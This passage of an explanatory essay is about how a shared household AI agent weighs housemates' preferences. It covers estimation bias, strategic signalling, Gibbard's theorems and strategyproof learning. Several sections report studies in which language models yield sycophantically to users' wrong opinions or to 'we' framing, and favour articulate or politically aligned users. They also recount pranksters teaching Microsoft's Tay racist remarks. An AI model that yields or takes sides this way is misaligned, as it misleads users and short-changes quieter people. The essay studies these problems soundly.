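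estimate = 5 + (*n*/(*n* + 10)) × (true utility − 5).

(The true utility appears here because a person's average rating tends towards it. The 10 would be appropriate if the random error in one rating had ten times the variance of people's real differences in taste.)

| | Comedy | Thriller |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, true | 9 | 3 |
| Chloe, true | 1 | 9 |
| True total | 10 | 12 |
| Ana, estimated from 90 observations | 8.6 | 3.2 |
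| Chloe, estimated from 10 observations | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Estimated total | 11.6 | 10.2 |

The agent correctly infers which film Ana and Chloe each prefer, but wrongly plays Ana's choice even though Chloe's preference is stronger. Ana's preference of 6 points shrinks to 5.4, while Chloe's preference of 8 points shrinks to 4. In effect, a point of Ana's utility counts 1.8 times as much as a point of Chloe's.

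Unlike the advantage from pooling, this advantage has a limit. Even with 900 observations instead of 90, Ana's preference would still be no more than 6 points after shrinkage. Chloe could reverse the result with 21 observations, and 31 would be enough no matter how much Ana said.

The agent's choice is statistically defensible. When ten ratings average 9, some of that is probably luck, and people with such a record typically have a true utility nearer 7. Adding up these cautious estimates identifies the film with the highest expected total utility, given what the agent knows. But although the estimates are right on average for people with Chloe's record, they are too mild for people with her tastes. The less someone says, the milder the estimates become, so the errors consistently favour people who say more.

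### What the remedies cost

To calculate the size of this effect over many choices, suppose each person's preference between two films follows a bell curve centred on indifference, the two people's preferences are unrelated, and ratings are as noisy as before. The last column below shows how much total utility each method gains over tossing a coin, as a percentage of the gain with perfect knowledge.

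| What the agent does | Ana gets the film she prefers | Chloe gets the film she prefers | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pools all 100 observations | 89% | 53% | 74% |
| Gives equal weights to cautious estimates | 78% | 64% | 84% |
| Uses only 10 observations of each person | 67% | 67% | 71% |
| Uses each person's plain average | 69% | 69% | 80% |
| Collects 80 more observations of Chloe | 73% | 73% | 95% |
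| Knows both people's preferences perfectly | 75% | 75% | 100% |

Equal weights are clearly better than pooling, both for Chloe and in total. Capping the number of observations makes Chloe and Ana equal, but mostly by giving the agent less information about Ana. Chloe gains 3 percentage points, while Ana loses 11.

Using plain averages is a simpler way to correct for the uncertainty. In the two-film example, it restores the true totals of 10 and 12, so the agent picks the thriller. But plain averages work badly when someone's record is very short. A film that Chloe once played by accident could determine what both women watch for weeks. If the agent had a single observation of Chloe, plain averages would give each woman the film she prefers 59% of the time and achieve 41% of the possible gain, compared with 70% of the gain under cautious estimates.

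Learning more about Chloe is the only remedy in the table that makes the two equal and also raises the total. Even ten more observations of her, instead of 80, raise the share of the possible gain from 84% to 89%, while ten more of Ana raise it by only 0.3 points. So even an agent that aims only to maximize the total should ask Chloe its next question.

These figures are based on the assumption that how much people say is unrelated to how much they care. Ana may talk more about films because they matter more to her, in which case she deserves some of her extra influence. But Chloe may be quiet because she works late or doesn't like talking to software, and the agent can't tell these reasons apart by counting messages.

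### Asking the quiet person

An agent that waits for people to speak up will hear mostly from those with strong objections. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel-planning agents, simulates this with travellers who reveal a preference only if the agent addresses them or a plan goes against something they feel strongly about.

Experiments with real people suggest that prompting them can bring out more information without improving their decisions. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), groups chose between cities, and each member knew some facts that the others didn't. Each person's initial facts made a city called Myloria look best, although it wasn't. A language model that facilitated the discussion got groups to share more information, and got the least active members to contribute more, without making discussions longer. Yet these groups were no more likely to choose the best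 city. People may have interpreted the new facts in Myloria's favour.

A shared agent that makes the decision itself could avoid that problem by changing its estimate of Chloe's utilities as soon as she answers, but it would still need her to answer. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to allocate money to charities. Facilitation increased the number of messages, but the extra ones came from the language model, not the people.

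Facilitation can also make groups agree more. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) found that groups with a language-model facilitator sent almost 60% more messages agreeing with a candidate choice than groups without one. In one of the two versions tested, the odds of a unanimous vote were about four times as high. More agreement is good if everyone has had a say, but a vote can also be unanimous because a quiet member gave in, so a developer shouldn't use agreement alone to measure whether the agent has included everyone.

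Because Chloe says less than the others, the agent asks her more questions, which she may find tiresome. The agent can limit this by asking only when her answer could change the choice. In the two-film example, the comedy leads by 1.4 points and Chloe's scores are uncertain, so asking her is worthwhile. The agent should probably ask in private, since she is more likely to say that anything is fine if asked in the house chat.

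### Who sounds as if they care most

Forceful wording can be evidence of a strong preference. If Chloe writes that she has been looking forward to sushi all week, the agent should raise its estimate of how much she wants it. But people use different language for the same strength of feeling, and an agent that takes words literally will give extra weight to people who speak in superlatives. If it responds to Chloe's enthusiasm by multiplying all her utilities by more than 1.5, its choice of dinner changes from Thai to sushi.

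Some group recommenders deliberately take personality into account. In 2009, Juan Recio-García and colleagues proposed one for films that used the Thomas-Kilmann questionnaire, which measures how assertive and how cooperative people are in a conflict. The scores may help predict what a group would settle on, but an agent that acts on the prediction lets assertive people get their way without having to argue. A developer could instead use the questionnaire to give more weight to people who usually yield.

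Language models might favour assertive people even without a personality score. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model with no explicit rule for settling conflicts may favour assertive wording or the people who speak most often. However, their benchmark tests whether models follow set rules for handling several users. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems* (2025) raises a similar worry about dominant opinions, but direct evidence is scarce.

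The closest experiment is in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), which put two simulated users on opposite sides of a debate in one conversation with a model. The models preferred expert users in 61.1% of their pairings, moderately competent users in 57.2% and low-competence users in 40.9%. Rhetorical strategy made less difference. The models also adopted left-leaning users' views more readily than right-leaning users' views, and their preferences were less evenly spread across the political spectrum than the votes of people who judged the original debates.

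An expert may have better arguments about policy, and a model should take those into account. But when the question is what to have for dinner, Chloe knows best what she likes, however badly she puts it. If the model favors skilled argument there too, it will choose meals that better suit the more articulate housemate.

Experiments with one user show more precisely which wording affects models. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 models about 42,000 factual questions, with or without a user's opinion about the answer. Wrong opinions misled every model. Presenting the opinion as shared by the user and the model ("we think the answer is…") had the largest effect, cutting average accuracy by 29 percentage points, to 28%. Opinions that the user admitted being unsure about had the smallest effect. Varying the user's claimed expertise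 or the pressure on the model changed accuracy by at most 2 points.

The effect of "we" is a concern for a shared agent because people often speak for their households. When Ana writes "we fancy Thai tonight", the agent may treat her wish as the wish of three people. The effect may be weaker in this case, since "we" in the experiment referred to the user and the model rather than the user and other people. The low influence of hesitant opinions is also a problem. Hesitation is useful evidence when someone states a fact, but someone who states a preference hesitantly may only be trying to be polite.

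More emphatic wording doesn't seem to increase a person's influence much. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a user pushed an answer on eight models over several turns. Plain repetition led the model to adopt the answer 15.0% of the time, compared with 13.2% for emotional wording and 12.9% for fallacious arguments. In 84% of the 2,453 cases where a model had adopted the answer by the end, it first did so right after the first push. For questions about personal choices, the figure was at least 92% for every model. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) found that repeating a claim eventually flips some answers but never flips others, however often the claim appears.

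Hostility can even reduce a person's influence. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), language models simulated members of a social network and read a post in favour of remote work. When the post also dismissed anyone who disagreed as not paying attention, the share of disagreeing readers who moved towards the writer's view fell from 53% to 27%. An assistant may react differently to a rude housemate, because it isn't playing someone with their own opinions.

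If these results carry over to groups, people who state a wish will have much more influence than people who don't, but stating it forcefully will add little. However, the single-user experiments didn't test competing wishes from different people. They also mostly measured whether a model gave up a correct answer, whereas a shared agent may be right to follow a stated wish.

The number of people who express a view also matters. *SDARE-Bench* (2026) tested how models respond to stigmatising remarks in group conversations. Models repeated the stigma more when the researchers replaced the target and the target's defender with more people who supported the stigma. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarise 1,000 opinions at a time, and every model represented the opinions of people who considered themselves in a minority less well than other people's. We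 don't know whether a model treats nine messages from Ana the same as messages from nine people. If it does, a group chat has the same problem as a shared login, even with a name on every message.

Telling a model to treat people equally may not make it do so. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that most models favoured some speakers over others because of when they spoke in the debate. Instructions to give speakers equal attention didn't help, but summarising in stages did. A shared agent could similarly write one short note on each person's wishes and choose from the notes alone, so that Ana's nine messages take up the same space as Chloe's one. Like a cap on observations, this would limit Ana's influence but discard some of what she said.

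### Who controls the account

Whoever controls the account can limit what the agent may do, which can settle a choice before the agent weighs anyone's preferences. If Ana limits dinner to $15 a head and sushi costs $18, the agent can't order sushi, no matter how much weight it gives Chloe's preferences. Ana may also connect the agent to her own email and shopping accounts, which gives it more data about her.

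Song, You and Lee (2021), in *I Might be Using His...But It is Also Mine!*, studied control of shared streaming accounts in South Korea. They surveyed 160 people and interviewed 31 who shared 13 accounts between them. The services gave each person a profile, and anyone with the password could change most settings, so control was nearly equal in principle.

How much say people had over a shared account depended on who paid. Slightly more than half of the people who shared accounts split the cost, and those interviewed felt entitled to use the account as they liked. In about two-fifths of cases, one person paid and let others in, usually family or friends. These owners expected the others to adapt to them. One said, "This account is mine, and I gave them access." Another set up the service on a friend's phone instead of sharing the password, which limited the friend to that phone.

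Owners also knew more, because the services emailed only them about new activity and several other users had never opened the settings page that showed the same information. When something went wrong, people turned to the owner, who often found this a burden. Someone who does the work of running an account can reasonably ask for more say over it, but Chloe can't object to a $15 limit she doesn't know about.

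Separate profiles didn't keep people's data separate, either. Users lent their profiles to parents, siblings and friends, often without telling the account owner, and one account had at least 16 users. A household agent that treated each profile as one person would give one vote to Chloe and one vote to a whole family sharing a profile.

In a smart home, this control extends to the building. Among the studies that Song and colleagues review, Geeng and colleagues found that other residents had trouble controlling a shared system when its main user was away, even if it was designed for several people. Ur and colleagues found that household devices often gave a person either full access or none. Zeng and colleagues suggested permissions that depend on where someone is, and notifications about what other people have done.

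At worst, whoever controls the account can use it to control the other people in the home. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020) describes how abusers use cameras, thermostats and speakers to monitor and harass their partners. Designers have paid little attention to this. The paper cites a review of 40 academic analyses of smart-home security, which together covered 29 kinds of attacker but almost never a domestic abuser. It also stresses that much monitoring at home is harmless or welcome, such as letting a partner know you are on the way home, and that parents have a duty to supervise young children. A setting that is reasonable in one household can therefore be dangerous in another.

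Monitoring also affects how much the agent learns about each person. If Ana can read everything Chloe tells the agent, Chloe will probably hold back, as people who shared chatbot accounts did. The agent's cautious estimates will then give Chloe less influence. A private channel for each user would help, as would notifying everyone when somebody changes a setting. Chloe would then learn about Ana's new spending limit, but the same feature could endanger someone with an abusive partner, who would learn that the person had just turned off location sharing.

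## When people signal strategically

If Chloe knows that the agent adds up everyone's scores, she can try to avoid a dinner she rates at 2 by behaving as if Thai were worth 0 to her and pizza 10. She might leave her curry untouched, order pizza for lunch, and tell the agent how much she enjoyed the pizza. This is strategic signalling, which means behaving or speaking so that the agent infers something false that benefits the signaller.

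| | Thai | Pizza | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Ben | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Chloe, truthfully | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Chloe, as she acts | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Sum with Chloe's true scores | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| Sum with the scores she acts out | 17 | 21 | 15 |

Pizza now wins 21 to 17, and Chloe gets a dinner worth 5 to her instead of 2. Ana and Ben lose 3 points each, so the household's true total falls from 19 to 16. A smaller lie would also have worked, since pizza still wins 18 to 17 if she scores Thai at 0 and pizza at 7. But no lie about her scores can get her sushi, because she already gives it the maximum of 10 and it still trails Thai by two points when she scores Thai at 0.

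Ana can counter Chloe's exaggeration with her own. If she acts as if Thai were worth 10 to her and everything else nothing, Thai beats pizza by 18 to 15. Once all three exaggerate, the agent infers only tens and zeros and can no longer tell how strongly anyone feels. A housemate who stays honest while the others exaggerate has less influence than they do.

### Taking the middle score

One defence is to score each dish by its median, the middle of the three scores. The medians are 8 for Thai, 5 for pizza and 4 for sushi, so Thai wins. Chloe's score for Thai is already the lowest of the three, so reducing it to 0 leaves the median at 8. Raising her score for pizza to 10 lifts its median only to 6, so Thai still wins.

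But the household can't rely on this defence for every menu. Suppose on another evening the choice is between a curry and a burger.

| | Curry | Burger |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 2 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 |
| Chloe | 6 | 7 |
| Median | 6 | 5 |

The curry wins, although Chloe slightly prefers the burger. This time her score is the median for the curry, so if she acts as if the curry were worth 0, its median drops to 3 and the burger wins.

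Medians work better for the thermostat, where the options lie on a single scale and each person has one ideal point. Suppose two housemates want 18 and 20 degrees, and Chloe wants 22. If the agent uses the average, she can claim to want 28 and get exactly 22. If it uses the median, claiming 28 changes nothing, and claiming less than 20 only makes the room colder. Hervé Moulin studied rules of this kind in 1980, and they are still the standard example of a group choice in which nobody can gain by lying. Few household decisions have this structure, though. Dishes, for example, have no natural order in which everyone likes a dish less the further it is from their favourite.

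### Gibbard's theorems

In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that this difficulty is general. He considered any procedure in which each person chooses an action and their combined actions determine the outcome. He called a procedure straightforward if everyone always has an action that is best for them, whatever the others do. He showed that a procedure that involves no chance and has three or more possible outcomes is straightforward only if one person can dictate the result.

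The better-known Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, applies this to voting. A voting rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. When three or more options can win and people may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof rules without randomness are dictatorships. Gibbard later extended his result to procedures that use chance. Roughly, the straightforward ones are lotteries over procedures in which either one person chooses from a fixed set of possibilities or the group chooses between a fixed pair.

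The 1973 theorem isn't limited to ballots, so it also applies when an agent watches what people do instead of asking them to vote. Chloe's action can be her whole record of orders, messages and uneaten curries. The agent's learning method and aggregation rule together turn three such records into one dinner. If any of the three dishes could be the result and no housemate dictates it, then for at least one person the best way to behave sometimes depends on how the others behave. Better inference doesn't change this, because the agent would just infer more precisely the preferences people act as if they have. Keeping the rule secret makes it harder to exploit but doesn't prevent exploitation, since the housemates can see which dinners arrive.

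The theorems show that opportunities to manipulate exist, but not that they are common. In *Lie on the Fly*, Naamani-Dery, Obraztsova and colleagues (2019) simulated a system that asks people to compare two options at a time, much as a household agent might, and combines the answers by Borda count. After each answer, the system revealed which options could still win. Simulated voters lied whenever a lie might help them, couldn't hurt them, and didn't contradict their earlier answers. With preferences from four real datasets, manipulation was rare and had little effect on the outcome. Another version postponed questions that gave voters a reason to lie, which reduced manipulation further but required more questions.

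### Teaching a robot that works for several people

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) applied Gibbard's results to machines that learn from behaviour. It starts with the assistance game, in which a robot works for one person but doesn't know at first what that person wants. The robot's goal is for the person to do well, so the person has every reason to teach it accurately. When the robot works for several people, it tries to maximise the sum of their utilities, while each of them cares about their own. Some of them may then do better by teaching it inaccurately. Fickinger and colleagues presented the paper at a workshop in July and followed it in December with a second paper of the same name, which explains more clearly when honesty is in a person's interest.

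In both papers, people first act for themselves while the robot watches, and the robot then acts for everyone. One common learning method pools all the demonstrations and finds the single set of rewards that makes them most likely. It describes behaviour by features, such as how many meals were spicy. Under those rewards, the robot's expected behaviour matches the average demonstration on these features.

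This gives each demonstrator a simple way to steer the robot. Suppose Ana and Ben each show it ten dinners, and eight of Ana's are spicy. Ben would like five spicy dinners in ten. If he shows the robot five, it learns to aim for 6.5, but if he shows it two, it aims for five. If his ideal were two, he would need to show it minus four. The best he could do is show it none, which would bring the average down to four.

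Fickinger and colleagues demonstrated strategic signaling with two simulated people moving around a grid of 30 squares. Each square had some mix of three features, and the second person valued the first two almost equally and the third not at all. The second person did best by being honest when the first person cared only about the first feature. But when the first person cared only about the third, a program found a misleading path that served the second person better than the honest one, and the robot changed its route as a result.

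The December paper shows that a computer can quickly find the best misleading path, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't protect against misleading demonstrations. However, the program had access to the other person's demonstration and the robot's learning method, both of which Chloe would have to guess.

### Favourites are not enough

Even if everyone is honest, the robot may not learn what it needs. Suppose two people choose among three options. The first values them at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the second at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, compared with 0.6 for each of the others. But if both always pick their favorite, neither picks the middle option, so the robot has no evidence that this option would be a good compromise.

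Fickinger and colleagues prove that for some preferences, a robot that watches perfectly reliable people and then commits to an option falls short of the best total by a fixed amount every time it acts, however long it watched. This loss doesn't arise with one person, because that person's favourite is also the best option overall. Occasional mistakes would help a robot that serves two people, because under the noisy-choice model people choose their second-best option more often than their worst, which reveals something about the rest of their preferences.

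### Lies that cost the liar something

Gibbard's theorem treats an action purely as a way to influence the outcome, but a person who orders lunch also eats it. If Chloe orders pizza to mislead the agent when she would rather have sushi, she loses 5 points on her own meal. Fickinger and colleagues propose learning from behaviour like this, where lying directly leaves a person worse off.

The December paper gives a condition under which honesty is everyone's best policy, no matter how the agent combines what it learns. Suppose the consequences of a person's own behaviour matter *b* times as much to them as the agent's later choice. Let *M* be the highest utility anyone can get from an option, and let *g* be the smallest gap between anyone's favourite and their next-best option. Honesty is then best if

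*b* > *M*/*g*.

A person who lies loses at least *bg*, because they have to take something other than their favourite. They can't gain more than *M*, even if the lie moves the agent from the worst possible choice to the best. For the housemates, *M* is 10 and *g* is 3, the gap between Thai and pizza for both Ana and Ben. Their own meals would have to matter more than 3.3 times as much to them as the shared dinner to guarantee that lying doesn't benefit them.

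The July paper reaches a similar condition by counting observations. Suppose the agent watches each person choose *T* meals for themselves, takes each person's most frequent choice as their favourite, and orders the dish that is the most people's favourite. To disguise her favourite, Chloe would have to lie in about half of her choices. Honesty is best for everyone if *T* is more than 2*M*/*g*, which for the housemates means at least seven meals each.

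That guarantee covers a single group dinner, but a household agent will use the same record for many. If it orders 30 dinners from that record, a successful lie could benefit the liar 30 times, and the same reasoning would require more than 200 meals from each person. These limits are cautious, but Chloe could still gain by misleading the agent. If four pizza lunches are enough to do it, she loses 20 points on the lunches and gains 3 at each dinner, so she is ahead by the seventh dinner. The remedy is therefore weakest for an agent that learns quickly from a few choices and then acts on them for a long time, which is the kind most people would want.

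A loss from signaling dishonestly can reduce manipulation even when it is too small to eliminate it. Fickinger and colleagues considered three people who each vote for one of three options, with the most popular option winning and ties broken at random. Each person's utilities add up to 1. Suppose one of the three, Chloe, faces one vote for her second choice and one for her third. Voting honestly produces a three-way tie, which gives her an average utility of ⅓. Voting for her second choice makes it win, so she does better by switching whenever she values it at more than ⅓, which is true for a third of all possible sets of utilities.

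Now suppose she also has to eat whatever she votes for, and that meal matters as much to her as the shared one. If her utilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, an honest vote gives her 0.5 from her own meal and ⅓ from the tie, or 0.83 in total, while switching gives her 0.4 from each meal, or 0.8. She therefore does better by voting honestly, though she would have lied if she were only announcing her choice. According to the December paper's calculations, switching is better for only a ninth of possible utilities in this case.

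The July paper says that one ninth of profiles are manipulable by announcing but not by demonstrating. The December paper's figures imply two ninths (a third minus a ninth), and working through the geometry confirms the December figures. Either way, having to demonstrate preferences instead of announcing them removes some opportunities to manipulate, but not all.

### Learning more than the favourite

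To find good compromises, the agent needs people to reveal their second and third choices honestly, as well as their first. Fickinger and colleagues designed a procedure for this. In each round, the agent lets every person choose an option, and it carries out the choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before. Since repeating a favourite gets them nothing and people prefer good things sooner, they choose options in their order of preference.

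An option earns a full point when someone chooses it in the first round, half a point in the second, a third of a point in the third, and so on. After each round, the robot has a small chance of stopping and picking an option at random. If it gets through every round, it picks an option with probability proportional to that option's points. Overall, the final choice has an even chance of being completely random.

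The best option's total utility is then at most on the order of √(*m* log *m*) times the expected total utility of the robot's choice, where *m* is the number of options. This limits distortion, the worst-case loss from using rankings alone. The result is notable for a procedure that also encourages honesty, but it is little help in choosing between three dishes because it leaves out a constant factor. A household would also have to accept that half of its final choices are random.

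### When signals are cheap

Chloe gives up nothing by typing "I can't stand Thai", so *b* is practically zero and Gibbard's theorem applies in full. Likes, star ratings and thumbs-down buttons require almost no sacrifice either. Demonstrations that require a sacrifice therefore give little protection to an agent that works mainly through chat, although it could compare what people write with what they order for themselves.

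Fickinger and colleagues discuss Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a real case where signals had little consequence for the sender. In 2016 Tay learned from messages people sent it on Twitter, and within a day pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks by sending it a great many extreme messages. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages would have damaged the sender's reputation.

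Housemates' concern for their reputations can also discourage lying. Ana and Ben have watched Chloe eat curry, so she can't easily claim in the house chat to hate it. A private channel makes it easier for a quiet person to say what they want, but it also makes lying safer because nobody else can challenge the lie. An agent could show each person's inferred scores to the whole household, though people who defer to others would then probably start hiding their preferences again.

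The agent could also trust costly signals more, for example by counting an order for more than a message. Someone on a tight budget would then have less influence, since they order less. Some people also lose less than others by faking a preference. If Ben likes Thai and pizza almost equally and detests sushi, he loses almost nothing by pretending that pizza is his favourite whenever that would help stop the agent from choosing sushi.

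The agent can check some claims against later evidence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) describes a system for reports such as whether a road is congested. The system later compares each report with data from road sensors and gives more weight to people who were right. Hao and Duan prove that honest reporting is then each person's best strategy, without any payments. A household agent could treat "the sushi place is closed tonight" or "I'll be home by seven" in this way, but it has no comparable data for checking whether Chloe likes Thai food.

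### Do people actually do this?

Surveys and an experiment suggest that strategic behaviour by users of recommender systems is fairly common, at least when people are trying to improve their own recommendations. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), by contrast, expects most users to simply pick what they like and strategic behaviour, if it exists at all, to be "relatively limited".

For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it. They told half the participants that their behaviour would determine personal recommendations at the end, and told the rest that the study was about the general population's taste. Before the second of two five-minute sessions, they told some participants that the system would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening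 time. In fact, the songs in both sessions were random.

People who heard that likes mattered used the like and dislike buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 for those who heard that listening time mattered. People who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes and made 3 more quick skips than those who didn't. They also spent less time on each song, apparently giving up some immediate enjoyment to train the system.

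People can press a button more often without lying, however. Someone who likes a song and says so because the system is recording their responses gives it better evidence. The experiment shows that people adapt their signals to how they think an algorithm will use them, but it doesn't show how many of the signals were false.

In the survey that followed, some participants said they had marked songs they didn't enjoy as liked to get more from the same artist or genre, while others ignored songs they did enjoy to avoid hearing too many similar ones. About 47% of participants described deliberately shaping their recommendations on real platforms, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten separate sessions, and the results varied widely between sessions, so the 47% is only a rough estimate.

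In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) surveyed TikTok users and found that nearly 60% deliberately curated their feeds. One respondent pressed "like" on animal videos and comedy to get away from darker content, without necessarily enjoying them. Another, who worked in retail, avoided looking up videos about it.

Haupt and colleagues then modelled a recommender that observes a new user for a while before deciding what to show them. In the model, users exaggerate whatever sets them apart from other groups. People with minority tastes may even avoid popular content they like, for fear that the recommender will classify them as mainstream. They do this even though the recommender has the same objective as its users. In the same way, Chloe might stop ordering pizza, which she quite likes, because it makes her look too much like Ana and Ben. Haupt and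 colleagues propose several remedies, including a mode in which people can enjoy something without affecting their recommendations. A household agent could offer a similar button for orders it shouldn't learn from.

These people were mostly shaping their own feeds, but with a shared agent, one person's signals also change what other people get. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025), 32 of 100 users of recommendation platforms said they had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw.

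They may have had unselfish motives. Fedorova and colleagues study campaigns in which people promote work that they believe an algorithm suppresses. In their model, a recommender may learn too little about a minority's tastes and show everyone what the majority likes. If enough majority users pretend to like something the minority loves, the recommender starts showing it to the minority. They must exaggerate enough for the system to detect the preference, but not so much that it misclassifies them as members of the minority. In a simulation with data from the book site Goodreads, this strategy improved recommendations for readers with niche tastes and barely affected overall accuracy. Ana could do the same for Chloe by ordering sushi now and then, so a false signal isn't always bad for the group.

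Designers of group recommenders worried early on that people would exaggerate their preferences to get their way. In 2004 Anthony Jameson described the Travel Decision Forum, which helped friends agree on a holiday and let them see one another's stated preferences. Seeing these preferences helped the friends understand each other, but it also showed them where exaggerating would have the most effect. Jameson therefore considered aggregation rules, such as the median, that give people less reason to exaggerate.

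None of these studies measured how often people mislead an agent at the expense of the people they live with. Housemates can see more of each other's behaviour than strangers on TikTok can, which makes it easier both to plan a lie that works and to catch one. They also usually care about each other to some extent, which the models of selfish users leave out.

### Paying for honesty with welfare

Economists can remove the incentive to lie by charging people for the harm their influence does to others. If Chloe's scores change dinner from Thai to pizza, Ana and Ben lose 6 points between them, so she would pay the equivalent of 6 points. She gains only 3 points from the change, so she would do better to be honest. But this method requires measuring everyone's utilities in money, and few households would want their agent to charge them for its decisions.

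Recent research has looked for methods that don't use payments, mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's comparisons of replies. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed that a single dishonest person can do serious damage to existing methods. In one of their examples, a system chooses between two options for two people. The first option is worth ½ to each person, and the second is worth ¾ to the first person and nothing to the other. If both people are honest, the first option wins with a total value of 1 against ¾. But the system learns how much each person values each feature of the options, so the first person can pretend to dislike the feature that the other values. Their reported values for that feature then cancel out, and the system picks the second option.

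Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that when *k* people give feedback, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the highest possible welfare. The proof turns the learning problem into a vote and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under that theorem, a strategyproof method must either follow one person, whom the others may disagree with completely, or choose between two fixed options, which may be worth almost nothing to anyone. For three housemates, such a method can guarantee no more than a third of the highest possible welfare.

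One method reduces the incentive to lie but doesn't eliminate it. It estimates how much each person values each feature, takes the median across people for each feature, and chooses cautiously to allow for uncertainty. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons the agent collects from each person.

The method suits a large group better than a household. Part of its welfare loss shrinks only as the group grows, because the median of many people's values tends to be close to their average. With three people, that part of the loss may remain however much data the agent collects. The guarantee also assumes that the agent can adjust each feature independently. For example, it would have to make dinner spicier without changing the price or the cooking time, and a menu of three dishes doesn't allow that.

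*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) similarly accepts some manipulation. It evaluates methods by how often the system gives each group its top choice. Under its proposed method, each group does best by reporting its top choice truthfully, but may still gain, up to a limit, by misreporting its other preferences.

Another approach is to ignore how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider an AI system that faces many separate choices between two options. Suppose it settles each one by a vote that records only which option each person prefers. Chloe can't gain by exaggerating, because the system ignores the strength of her preference, and voting for the option she likes less can only hurt her. This works because each vote has two options and no vote affects another. If the winner of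 a vote between Thai and pizza were then put to a vote against sushi, the votes would no longer be separate, and people could again gain by lying.

Their main example of a strategyproof method is random dictatorship, a lottery in which the system picks one person at random for each choice and does what that person wants. Nobody gains by lying about their favourite, since their report matters only when the agent follows it. The method works with three dishes too. If each housemate has an equal chance, the agent orders Thai two-thirds of the time and sushi one-third. The expected total is 17.7, lower than the 19 from always ordering Thai but higher than the 16 the household gets when Chloe successfully exaggerates under averaging.

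Ignoring strength of feeling can greatly reduce welfare. If Ana and Ben barely prefer Thai while Chloe desperately wants sushi, both methods usually give the majority its way. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the welfare loss from random dictatorship can be arbitrarily large. They then calculated the loss for real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot replies and trolley problems. It was limited in all four, because few cases set a small group's very strong preferences against a large majority's weak ones. These results may be less reassuring for a household of three, where one person with an unusual taste is a third of the group. The researchers also assumed that everyone's recorded choices were honest, so their calculation measures how much welfare is lost by protecting against lying but not how much lying the protection would prevent.

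Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people can gain by misreporting their preferences when a system pools their comparisons, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) repeats the warning. But Wojtowicz and colleagues find that pooling can be strategyproof if people choose consistently and the system answers each question at random, in proportion to how people voted on it. A false vote then only makes the answer the voter doesn't want more likely. The incentive to lie returns if the system always picks the highest-scoring option, because a false vote against a close rival can decide the winner. So a developer who makes the agent predictable by having it always order the highest-scoring dinner gives the housemates a reason to mislead it.

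## Fairness over repeated decisions

An agent that always orders the highest-scoring dinner will also keep ordering the same one. As long as the housemates' scores don't change, adding them up picks Thai on Monday, on Tuesday and on every evening after that. Chloe might not mind one curry that two other people badly wanted. After a month, though, she has eaten thirty dinners that she rates at 2, even though the agent's thirtieth decision was no worse than its first. (Ana and Ben may get tired of Thai, but pizza is next in line and sushi is still last.)

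### Measuring who has lost out

To notice the problem, the agent needs a satisfaction record, a running account of how well past choices have served each user. *Sequential group recommendations based on satisfaction and disagreement scores* (Stratigi, Pitoura and colleagues, 2021) defines two measures for this. A person's satisfaction with a choice is the utility they received divided by the most they could have received, so a Thai dinner gives Ana and Ben a satisfaction of 1 and Chloe 0.2. Disagreement is the difference between the highest and lowest average satisfaction in the group, where each person's average covers all rounds so far.

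| Three dinners | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Disagreement | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai, Thai, Thai | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 57 |
| Thai, Thai, sushi | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 53 |
| Thai, pizza, sushi | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 50 |
| Pizza, pizza, pizza | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 48 |

Replacing one Thai dinner with sushi more than halves the disagreement and lowers the household's utility by 4 points. Having each dish once reduces disagreement further but lowers utility by another 3 points. Low disagreement can't be the only goal, because a dinner that everyone hates equally has a disagreement of zero. Stratigi and colleagues therefore look for recommendations that also keep satisfaction high.

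Dividing each person's scores by the score of their best option corrects for differences in the units of their scales, but not in their zero points. For example, adding 10 to all of Chloe's scores would raise her satisfaction with a Thai dinner from 0.2 to 0.6.

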